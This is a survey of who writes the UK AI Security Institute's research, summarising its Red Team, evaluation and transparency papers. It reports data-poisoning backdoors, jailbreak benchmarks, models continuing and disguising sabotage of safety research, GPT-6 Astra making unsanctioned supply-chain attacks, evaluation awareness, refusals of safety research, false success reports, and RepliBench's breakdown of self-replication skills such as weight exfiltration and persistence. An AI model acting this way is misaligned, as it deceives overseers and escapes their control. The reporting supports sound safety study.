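# Who writes the UK AI Security Institute's research: a survey of its authors

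## The institute, its research teams and how its papers are signed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI systems, brief officials on the risks, and publish some of their work as papers, blog posts and free software. In November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government formed it from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team it had set up earlier that year. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described a body that would evaluate AI systems, do basic safety research and share information, but would not be a regulator.

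That last limit still shapes AISI's work. Much of its reputation rests on pre-deployment testing, or testing models before their developers release them to the public, and developers take part voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. They also write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

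The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so papers from its first fifteen months carry the older name. Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the department tied the change to a focus on serious risks with security implications and created a criminal misuse team at the same time. The initials stayed the same, but researchers often write "UK AISI" because other countries have since set up similar institutes.

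The parent department has changed too. In a July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government announced that it would divide the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. In October 2026, AISI's home page still placed it in the old department.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown quickly. In May 2024, it reported on its blog that its technical team had more than 30 researchers. By June 2026, its "About" page listed more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. The institute also employs policy, strategy and operations staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a September 2026 notice about a departing AISI strategist, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over about two years.

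The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its Red Team, from July 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 depending on level. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector. A publication record helps applicants but is not required; the institute's September 2026 advert called a first-author conference paper "welcome evidence".

### Who leads it

AISI has had three directors in three years. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior AI post in the parent department in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete was the new director and Nate Burnikell the chief strategy officer.

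De Zoete had led the setting up of the institute while he was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a post he held until July 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell had been Head of Safety in the taskforce that preceded AISI and later Deputy Director of AISI's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. On 30 November 2026 AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and called both men its "Directors". Either Burnikell's title had changed since August or AISI was using the word loosely.

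Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, became Chief Technology Officer in the spring of 2024. From August 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as Vice-Chair of AISI, Security Advisor to the government's new AI Taskforce, and part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement did not name a new Chief Technology Officer.

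It is harder to establish who leads the science. In June 2026 AISI's "About" page listed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as Chair, Geoffrey Irving as Chief Scientist and Christopher Summerfield as Research Director. Irving has since left. Summerfield may have left too, because AISI invited expressions of interest in the post of Research Director on its October 2026 job board, but it uses such invitations to collect candidates before a vacancy exists. The June page is the latest dated statement of his title.

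### The research teams

Most of the teams use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between models. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. This is harder to measure than what it can do, partly because a model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

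The outline below combines the October 2026 job board, the categories on AISI's blog and AISI's *Our Research Agenda* from May 2025.

| Team | What it studies | Recent work on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | Weaknesses in AI models and their protections; sub-teams cover alignment, misuse and control | Simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains (September 2026) |
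| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | How well models can carry out cyber attacks, and whether they could act beyond human control | An estimate that the length of cyber tasks models finish unaided doubles every few months (May 2026) |
| Chem-Bio | How far models help with chemistry and biology that people could turn to harm | A test of whether filtering the training data makes protein models safer (October 2026) |
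| Science of Evaluation | How to measure models accurately | A tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough (2026) |
| Model Transparency | Whether people will still be able to oversee AI systems as these improve | A report on ways that oversight could degrade (May 2026) |
| Human Influence | How AI systems persuade, deceive or manipulate people | A large study of persuasion by chatbots, in *Science* (December 2025) |
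| Alignment | How reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how to improve that | A search for someone to lead work on risks from AI agents (October 2026) |
| Core Technology | The tools and infrastructure on which other teams run their tests | Release of parts of AISI's research software (June 2026) |

The protections that the Red Team attacks are mostly safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Its alignment sub-team looks for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or showing behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. The protein models in the Chem-Bio test were open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and modify them. AISI found the filtering effective, though it may not last once someone trains the model further. The only job description for Core Technology comes second-hand, from a reposted advert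 in Taffin's *AI Security Institute*. Like the table, it describes software and systems for running evaluations at scale.

Team names are an unreliable guide to older work. In its May 2025 agenda, AISI treated cyber misuse and autonomous systems as separate areas, but by October 2026 it was recruiting for one combined team. The blog once had regular posts under "Control" and "Safety Cases" (a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting). The last Control post dates from December 2025, and a July 2026 article on AISI's "Control Red Team" is filed under "Red Team". A February 2025 post about evaluating safeguards is also filed there, although AISI still used the name "Safeguards Analysis team" in the agenda it published three months later. AISI has probably relabelled its archive. If so, the label on an old post shows which team the work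 would belong to today, and its authors may have been in a different team when they did it.

### How names get onto the work

Authorship is easiest to establish for research papers. AISI's publication pages list the authors, and most of the papers are also on the preprint server arXiv, with the authors in an order they chose. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has often supervised it. Some papers include a note on who did what.

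Unlike its papers, nearly all of the institute's blog posts are written as "we" with no named author, including the most consequential ones. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its blog index lists no individual author for the incident report or for the October follow-up on why the model behaved that way. The posts with named authors are mostly messages from senior people: Irving's on why he joined (October 2024), Beaumont's review of the year (December 2025), and the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell.

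Biographies can connect some people to work that AISI published without names. AISI's site has pages for individual staff, and several of them also have short profiles at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety where they are mentors. In the profile *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, for instance, MATS places Souly on the Red Team, credits her with contributions to pre-deployment evaluations, and refers the reader to a blog post about Anthropic and OpenAI for details.

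The profiles go out of date. MATS's *Xander Davies* gives his title as "Safeguards Team Lead", but the text below it says he leads the Red Teaming group. The second description was current in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) introduced him as the leader of the red team.

### The contributor list of the Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public analysis of two years of testing, covering more than 30 AI systems. In it, AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. It also reports that success rates on tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60%, and that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A single list of 66 contributors covers the whole report,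 in rough alphabetical order of first name, without roles or teams.

Take six researchers whose names recur on AISI papers. Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk, Eric Winsor and Cozmin Ududec are in the list. Sid Black and Herbie Bradley are not. (Hannah Rose Kirk, who is also there, is a different person from Robert Kirk.)

The list doesn't explain how people were chosen for it, so readers can't tell much about someone's role from whether they are named. The report pools results going back to November 2023, so someone who built a test in 2024 and then moved on could easily be missing. Someone who is listed may never have run a test. Leung, who was then Chief Technology Officer, and Burnikell are listed the same way as every engineer. The order isn't informative either, because the 66 names are sorted by first name. Davies is last because his begins with X.

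So the list does not show who led the report, who wrote it or who ran the experiments. For example, the report says AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, meaning to get them to ignore their safeguards. The list does not connect this result to Souly, Davies or anyone else, though it is reasonable to guess that the Red Team measured it, given what the team does. A reader who wants a name has to find a separate paper with an ordinary byline.

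### Staff, secondees and collaborators

Even an ordinary byline doesn't show who belongs to AISI, because the institute does much of its research with others. In 2025 it studied data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It worked with the security company Irregular on how computing budgets affect cyber tests, and it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart. Some authors on such joint papers openly work for a company whose models AISI also tests, and AISI's own staff may be a minority.

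AISI also pays for research by outsiders, which makes it even harder to tell who its authors are. In 2024 it published a blog post that it had paid the research group Epoch AI to write, based on interviews with AI researchers. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects on alignment. People working on such projects may thank AISI in their papers and may later join it, but a grant does not make them staff.

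Some people at AISI also belong to another institution. The July 2026 Red Team advert distinguishes direct employees from those who join through "other employment arrangements such as secondments", in which a person works at AISI for a time while another organisation remains the employer. The partnership that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 also provided for transfers of expert staff. Davies leads the Red Team while he is a doctoral student at Oxford under the computer scientist Yarin Gal, so his papers could reasonably carry Oxford's name, AISI's or both.

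The affiliation beside a name on a dated paper is the best single guide to where an author worked, better than an outdated profile or a contributor list without roles. It can still mislead, because papers often appear months after the work, and authors who have moved in the meantime may list their new employer, their old one or both.

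## Red Team authors: Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk and Eric Winsor

Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk and Eric Winsor work on AISI's Red Team. Xander Davies, a doctoral student at Oxford, heads the team. He previously studied computer science at Harvard and, according to MATS, founded the Harvard AI Safety Team.

The team's early papers were mostly about misuse, meaning whether a person can get a model to help with something harmful. More recent ones are about what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The change shows on the AI Security Institute's blog around November 2025, and Souly and Kirk have made the same shift over their careers.

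### Alexandra Souly

Souly studied mathematics at Cambridge and machine learning at University College London (UCL). She has been a software engineer at Microsoft and an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Her MATS profile, online in December 2025, gives no dates for these jobs and lists her title as technical staff. She was still publishing as an AISI researcher in September 2026.

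Souly was first author of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which she began with Berkeley researchers before she joined AISI. Many researchers then counted a jailbreak as a success whenever the model did not refuse, even if its answer was vague or wrong. StrongREJECT is a benchmark of 313 harmful questions, with a language model to grade the answers. The grader gives a refusal 0 and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 twice, once for how specific it is and once for how convincing it is. The score for that answer is the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On this measure many jailbreaks did much worse than their inventors had reported, partly because the prompts that prevented a refusal also made the answers worse.

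AgentHarm (2024) extended the question to agents, which are models that use tools such as email over several steps. Souly was its second author, and the partner was Gray Swan AI, a security company. The benchmark has 110 basic malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and the agents work with simulated tools. Each task has its own checklist, so an agent that completes half the steps gets partial credit. AgentHarm reports refusals separately. It also includes harmless versions of the tasks, because an agent can get a low harm score through incompetence. Leading models at the time carried out many of the malicious requests without any jailbreak.

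Both benchmarks ranked systems that are now long out of date, so their results no longer describe leading models. StrongREJECT's grader stayed in use longer, and Souly used a version of it in her next large project, on data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how many planted documents it takes to corrupt a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Bigger models therefore seemed safer, because they train on so much text that even a small percentage would be an impractical number of documents.

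The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase but behave normally otherwise. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training data.

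Souly ran most of the follow-up experiments. Some involved fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The pattern held there too, even when the team used 100 times as much clean data.

The study removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe from poisoning, but it does not demonstrate a working attack on a released product. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic itself describes the study as one of "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers did not check whether such a backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models get before release. In one set of experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened it. Thirteen billion parameters is also small compared with leading models.

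### Robert Kirk

Kirk finished his doctorate at UCL in January 2025. He studied generalisation, or how far what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. At AISI he first worked on safeguards against misuse, particularly for open-weight models. According to a MATS profile online in October 2026, he is the acting lead of the alignment sub-team, which is separate from AISI's Alignment Team.

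The research organisation FAR.AI's page *Robert Kirk* lists a September 2025 paper of his on 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. These models are hard to safeguard because a company can put filters and monitors around a model it runs on its own servers, but loses that control once it releases the weights.

One proposed answer is to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which he and Davies also wrote with eight others, tries this with a filter that searches the training text for suspicious keywords. In one version, a small classifier then checks the flagged documents so that ordinary biology can stay in. The keyword search flagged less than 10% of documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

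The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological weapons and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Other researchers had usually undone existing protections with a few hundred steps.

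The weakness is that a model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The team also relied on an indirect measure, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A low score on it is only a rough sign that a model would be useless to an attacker.

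#### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A misaligned model could do this work badly on purpose. Kirk's sub-team tests for this behaviour, though AISI's blog summary of its largest such test does not name the researchers.

That summary, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, dates from April 2026. The researchers placed four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 scenarios as agents doing research inside an AI company. In some scenarios, the research threatened the model's continued operation. None of the four sabotaged the work unprompted.

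In a harder test, AISI gave models the record of a task in which another model had already started to sabotage the research, to see whether they would correct the sabotage or continue it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it carried on and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign while its private reasoning showed otherwise. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI does not know why Mythos Preview's was higher.

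The unprompted test is the better guide to ordinary use, since few models will inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt. UK AISI argues this could happen where a company has several models working on the same project.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports an earlier round, in which AISI found no sabotage by three older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. However, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. In the April round, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

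#### What makes misbehaviour more likely?

Kirk is the fourth of five authors on *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of model propensities. Critics had complained that research in this area was a collection of anecdotes without proper controls, and the researchers accepted much of that criticism. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, the model sorted messages for a chief executive and could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the model. In another, it ran a spam filter and could hide a security alert about an AI system.

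The researchers then varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own ends, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The analysis was a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour:

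odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b is the starting level for a given model and workplace, and each c is the estimated effect of one feature F. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds.

To compare the two groups of features, the team averaged how well the strategic features predicted behaviour alone and how much they added to a statistical model that already included the others. The strategic features accounted for about half of what the statistical model could explain, and for most AI models the share was between 30% and 70%. This share did not clearly rise or fall as the AI models became more capable. More capable models did react more strongly to a conflict of goals, but the team found an innocent explanation for some of that. In one workplace, Claude models facing a conflict often stopped to ask the user for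 clarification, which counted as failing to carry out an urgent request.

The models also misbehaved about as often whether or not misbehaviour would achieve anything. This suggests that they were not carefully weighing consequences, which is reassuring if it holds up. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the models may have missed whether misbehaviour would achieve anything, because this feature was often subtler than the others.

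The behaviour was also rare. In the first versions of the tests, the researchers typically saw none and had to adjust the settings until some appeared. They made those adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid building their conclusion into the test. That protects the comparison between features, but the overall rates still come from artificial settings.

### When a model suspects a test

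Evaluation awareness makes all of these results harder to interpret. The four Claude models in the April sabotage study could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. A model inclined to sabotage research would have good reason to behave well if it suspected a test, so a score of zero could mean either that the model lacks the inclination or that it is hiding it. Kirk, writing as RobertKirk on the forum LessWrong, has argued that telling a model that humans will review its work may not convince it, and may even alert it to an alignment test.

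In the propensity study, the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test, and they did so more when their goals conflicted with those of the humans. Because the conflict changed both the models' behaviour and their suspicion of being tested, it is difficult to say how much of the change in behaviour was due to the suspicion.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In September 2026 Souly was first author of *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, with Kai Fronsdal, Abby D'Cruz, Davies and Kirk. They gave OpenAI's model difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident, to see whether it would attack software projects outside the exercise. They turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

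GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios. The team also tried adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks, this reduced attempts from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The model may have made some of these attacks because it thought it was in a simulation. It often discussed that possibility and sometimes gave it as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have raised the rate of attacks, but point out that the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also false. It once dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as fake because it miscounted the 64 characters as 63. The model broke its instructions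 whether or not it believed the targets were real.

Souly and Kirk are mentors in a MATS stream whose description, *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, outlines research they hope to do next. One proposed project would investigate whether models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour without mentioning this in their reasoning. If they can, checking the reasoning for signs of suspicion, as both of these studies did, will miss those cases.

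### Eric Winsor

Less is on record about Winsor. He has a degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan and tests the safeguards of leading models. His undated MATS profile lists him as a research engineer in the heading and a research scientist in the text below. The difference may not mean much, because AISI has recruited for both jobs in a single advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for the misuse sub-team.

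An Eric Winsor at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, co-wrote *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), a paper on how to understand what happens inside a model. Two of his co-authors, Sid Black and Jacob Merizian, later joined AISI, so he is probably the same person, though the MATS profile does not mention Conjecture.

At AISI, Winsor co-wrote *AgentHarm* with Souly and Davies. His absence from the bylines of the data-poisoning paper, *Deep Ignorance*, the propensity study and the GPT-6 Astra report fits a role on the misuse side of the team. Winsor, Souly and Kirk have also worked on papers about the limits of safeguards, and the wider Red Team publishes on how to monitor models that might be misaligned.

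### Publishing with the companies they test

Some of these researchers write papers with companies whose models they also test. The data-poisoning paper has 13 authors, three of whom listed Anthropic as an affiliation. One of the three, Javier Rando, carried out the main experiments with advice from the other two. About six months later, AISI published its sabotage tests of four Anthropic models. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether researchers will judge a company's models as strictly when they expect to work with its staff again.

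The bylines are somewhat reassuring, because the poisoning paper doesn't rate any Anthropic model, and the GPT-6 Astra report, which does rate OpenAI's models, has no OpenAI author. Four of the report's authors are AISI staff and Fronsdal is a research affiliate. AISI also published unflattering findings about both companies' models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview disguised sabotage, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors.

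AISI says that cooperation makes the models safer, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" to improve security. The News Times version of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) includes a similar quote about the companies: "They actually strengthen their system with us." According to the same article, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

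This is a good argument for working with the companies, but it does not settle whether the testers are independent of them. The sabotage study used models that Anthropic had not yet released, and the GPT-6 Astra report relied on access to the model's full private reasoning. Only the developers can grant such access, and they can withdraw it, so the testers would depend on them even if the two sides never wrote another paper together.

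## Evaluation authors: Cozmin Ududec, Sid Black and Kobi Hackenburg

Cozmin Ududec, Sid Black and Kobi Hackenburg have mostly studied what models can do, while the Red Team's recent papers are mostly about what models tend to do. The three researchers' methods have little in common. Ududec works on the statistics of testing. Black has built tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself, and Hackenburg runs experiments on how far chatbots can change people's political opinions.

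### Cozmin Ududec

Ududec leads the Science of Evaluation team. *Coz Ududec*, a MATS page for its Winter 2026 cohort, and *Cozmin Ududec*, a MATS profile that cites several papers from 2026, both give him that title. He joined AISI early and has also co-led the team responsible for pre-deployment testing.

Ududec has a doctorate in physics from the University of Waterloo and the Perimeter Institute, and worked on deriving quantum theory from simple first principles. Before AISI he was chief scientist at a startup in Cambridge, where he led 25 researchers trying to make electricity grids more efficient and cut their emissions.

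He is last author on two AISI papers on measurement, one on how to analyse test scores and the other on how much computing to allow during a test.

#### Why a plain average can mislead

Evaluators usually report a model's score as a plain average. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that this ignores how the data are grouped. Evaluators often run the same question several times, and each question belongs to a benchmark within a wider domain such as coding. Results from the same group tend to be similar, so they are not independent evidence.

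Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always succeeding on five of them and always failing on the other five. Its success rate over the 100 attempts is 50%. If the results were independent, the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance may have moved an estimate) would be 5 percentage points. But the repeats added no information, so the evaluator has only ten pieces of evidence and a standard error of about 16 points. Real data can look similar. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, the models usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one.

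HiBayES is a method and a software package for analysing such data. For several domains, its statistical model looks like this in simplified form:

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log-odds(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

nⱼ is the number of questions in domain j, and pⱼ is the model's true success rate there. The second line links the domains by assuming that their success rates, on the log-odds scale, vary around a shared average μ with a typical spread σ. The analyst first states which values of μ and σ seem plausible. The software then draws thousands of combinations of values that fit both those assumptions and the data. The range that holds 95% of the draws measures the uncertainty.

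Because the domains share an average, each one's estimate borrows from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose a model averages 60% and its scores on different benchmarks typically lie about 10 points from that average. On one benchmark it gets 9 questions out of 10 right. With so few questions, the standard error is about 15.5 points, so the benchmark's own score gets a weight of only

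10² / (10² + 15.5²) ≈ 0.29

and the estimate is 60 + 0.29 × 30, or about 69%. If the model had got 900 out of 1,000 right, the weight would be 0.98 and the estimate 89%. This is a shortcut. HiBayES works on the log-odds scale and estimates the average and the spread from the data.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all 8,025 answers is 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains, with a wide uncertainty range. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two domain scores by hand would give a similar figure, but this would not reliably measure its uncertainty. Counting both domains equally is a choice, and someone who mainly wants a model for reasoning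 might prefer the 78%.

The method made less difference to comparisons between models. When the team compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, ordinary significance tests and HiBayES found similar differences, though HiBayES showed more clearly how large they were.

HiBayES also has a rule that two models count as equally good if one model's range lies entirely inside the other's. That seems too lenient when data are scarce. A model tested on only a handful of questions will have a very wide range, which may contain the other model's range for that reason alone.

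A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, supports the main argument. It found that methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap, an alternative that accounts for the grouping, was four times as sensitive to the amount of data when estimating the effect of extra reasoning. The researchers put their models into the HiBayES package, so the study is probably not an independent check. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early to save money, uses the same approach to check whether shorter runs lead to the same conclusions.

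#### What a small computing budget hides

Evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much that limit matters. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks, and let them submit new answers repeatedly.

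| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
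| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because evaluators already allow large budgets on them, not because compute is unimportant there. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI blog post on the Science of Evaluation team's work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget.

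The two large gains call for some caution because they varied a lot between models, the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the scoring was generous. A run on these two benchmarks counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and in half the runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

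The finding matters most for cyber tests, because a hacker can see whether an attack worked, while someone asking a medical question has nobody to check the model's answers. AISI measures cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

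AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit for its earlier estimate that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. It now tests models at several token budgets and is looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Even with more computing, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### Sid Black

Black co-founded Conjecture and EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open language models. At EleutherAI, he co-wrote the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Herbie Bradley also worked at EleutherAI before AISI. MATS's page *Sid Black* describes Black as a research scientist building autonomy evaluations at AISI. The page uses the institute's old name, so it probably predates the February 2025 name change. AISI's undated staff page, also titled *Sid Black*, lists him as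 a research engineer.

#### Could an AI agent copy itself?

Black is first author of RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025. It tests the skills an AI agent would need to spread copies of itself across the internet without human help. AISI's *RepliBench*, a blog post on the work, divides them into four areas:

- **Obtaining model weights.** The agent has to copy its own trained parameters out of a protected system. In one task the weights are encrypted.
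- **Replicating onto computers.** It has to set up a working copy of itself on other machines, and that copy has to be able to do the same.
- **Obtaining resources.** It needs money or computing power, so tasks include opening a cloud-computing account and passing an identity check with a fake ID and matching selfie.
- **Persistence.** It has to keep its access for a long time and avoid coming back under human control. One task is to build a system for directing a network of machines.

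The researchers ran the tests in closed environments and simulated outside services such as cloud providers where they could. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Ten attempts is fairly generous, but an agent trying to escape might well get more than one.

The models could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent suitably sized machines and make cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, often because they drew crude ID cards with a few lines of code. They also had trouble stealing weights protected by realistic defences and setting up copies of themselves that would keep running.

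Some failures may not show a lack of ability. Models sometimes reported success without doing anything, or refused because they detected that they were in a simulation. This weakens the safety argument RepliBench was meant to support, that a model unable to do all these tasks probably cannot replicate. Passing every task would not show that a model can replicate, because it could still fail to combine the skills in the real world.

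AISI has published conflicting figures for the size of the benchmark. The blog post gives 65 tasks in its text and 86 in a figure caption, and reports tests on seven models. The publication page for *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, gives 201 tasks and five models. Neither page explains the difference or names the models. The figures may come from different drafts, or from different ways of counting variants of a task. The blog post gives 20 groups of tasks with both of its counts, so that number is safer to use.

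These results are now old. In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute found a sharp rise in success on self-replication tests, but it describes the tasks as simplified. In March 2026, the institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the closed environments where evaluators run them. Both evaluations cover only parts of self-replication, so they do not establish that a model can copy itself from start to finish.

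#### The Model Transparency team

Black's more recent posts on LessWrong come from the Model Transparency team, which Joseph Bloom runs. Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, did independent research on the inner workings of models, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for AI safety researchers. In 2026 his team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

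In a LessWrong discussion of AISI staff's incentives, Bloom argued that civil servants cannot have significant conflicts of interest and that many senior staff could work at a leading AI company but choose not to. He conceded that more junior staff might hope for such a job.

Black and Bloom have both worked on models that hide their abilities during tests. With their colleague Satvik Golechha, they also studied whether a model that learns to cheat in training becomes misaligned in other ways.

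Such research often requires looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. vLLM-Lens, a free tool the team released in 2026, lets researchers read and change activations while the model runs. According to its download page, *vLLM-lens*, Alan Cooney developed the tool and Black had the original idea for one part of the design.

The tool's main advantages are speed and scale. In the team's own test, described in *vLLM-Lens*, it was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single processor, although a planned version of one alternative would close the gap. It also ran on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. Scale matters because other researchers had found evaluation awareness in that model but not in smaller ones. The tool is less flexible than the alternatives and gives access to only one part of a model's internal activity.

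### Kobi Hackenburg

Hackenburg studies persuasion. He listed both AISI and the University of Oxford as affiliations in July 2025, and AISI lists his main study under its Human Influence team. In 2026 that team also published work on chatbot flattery and on whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

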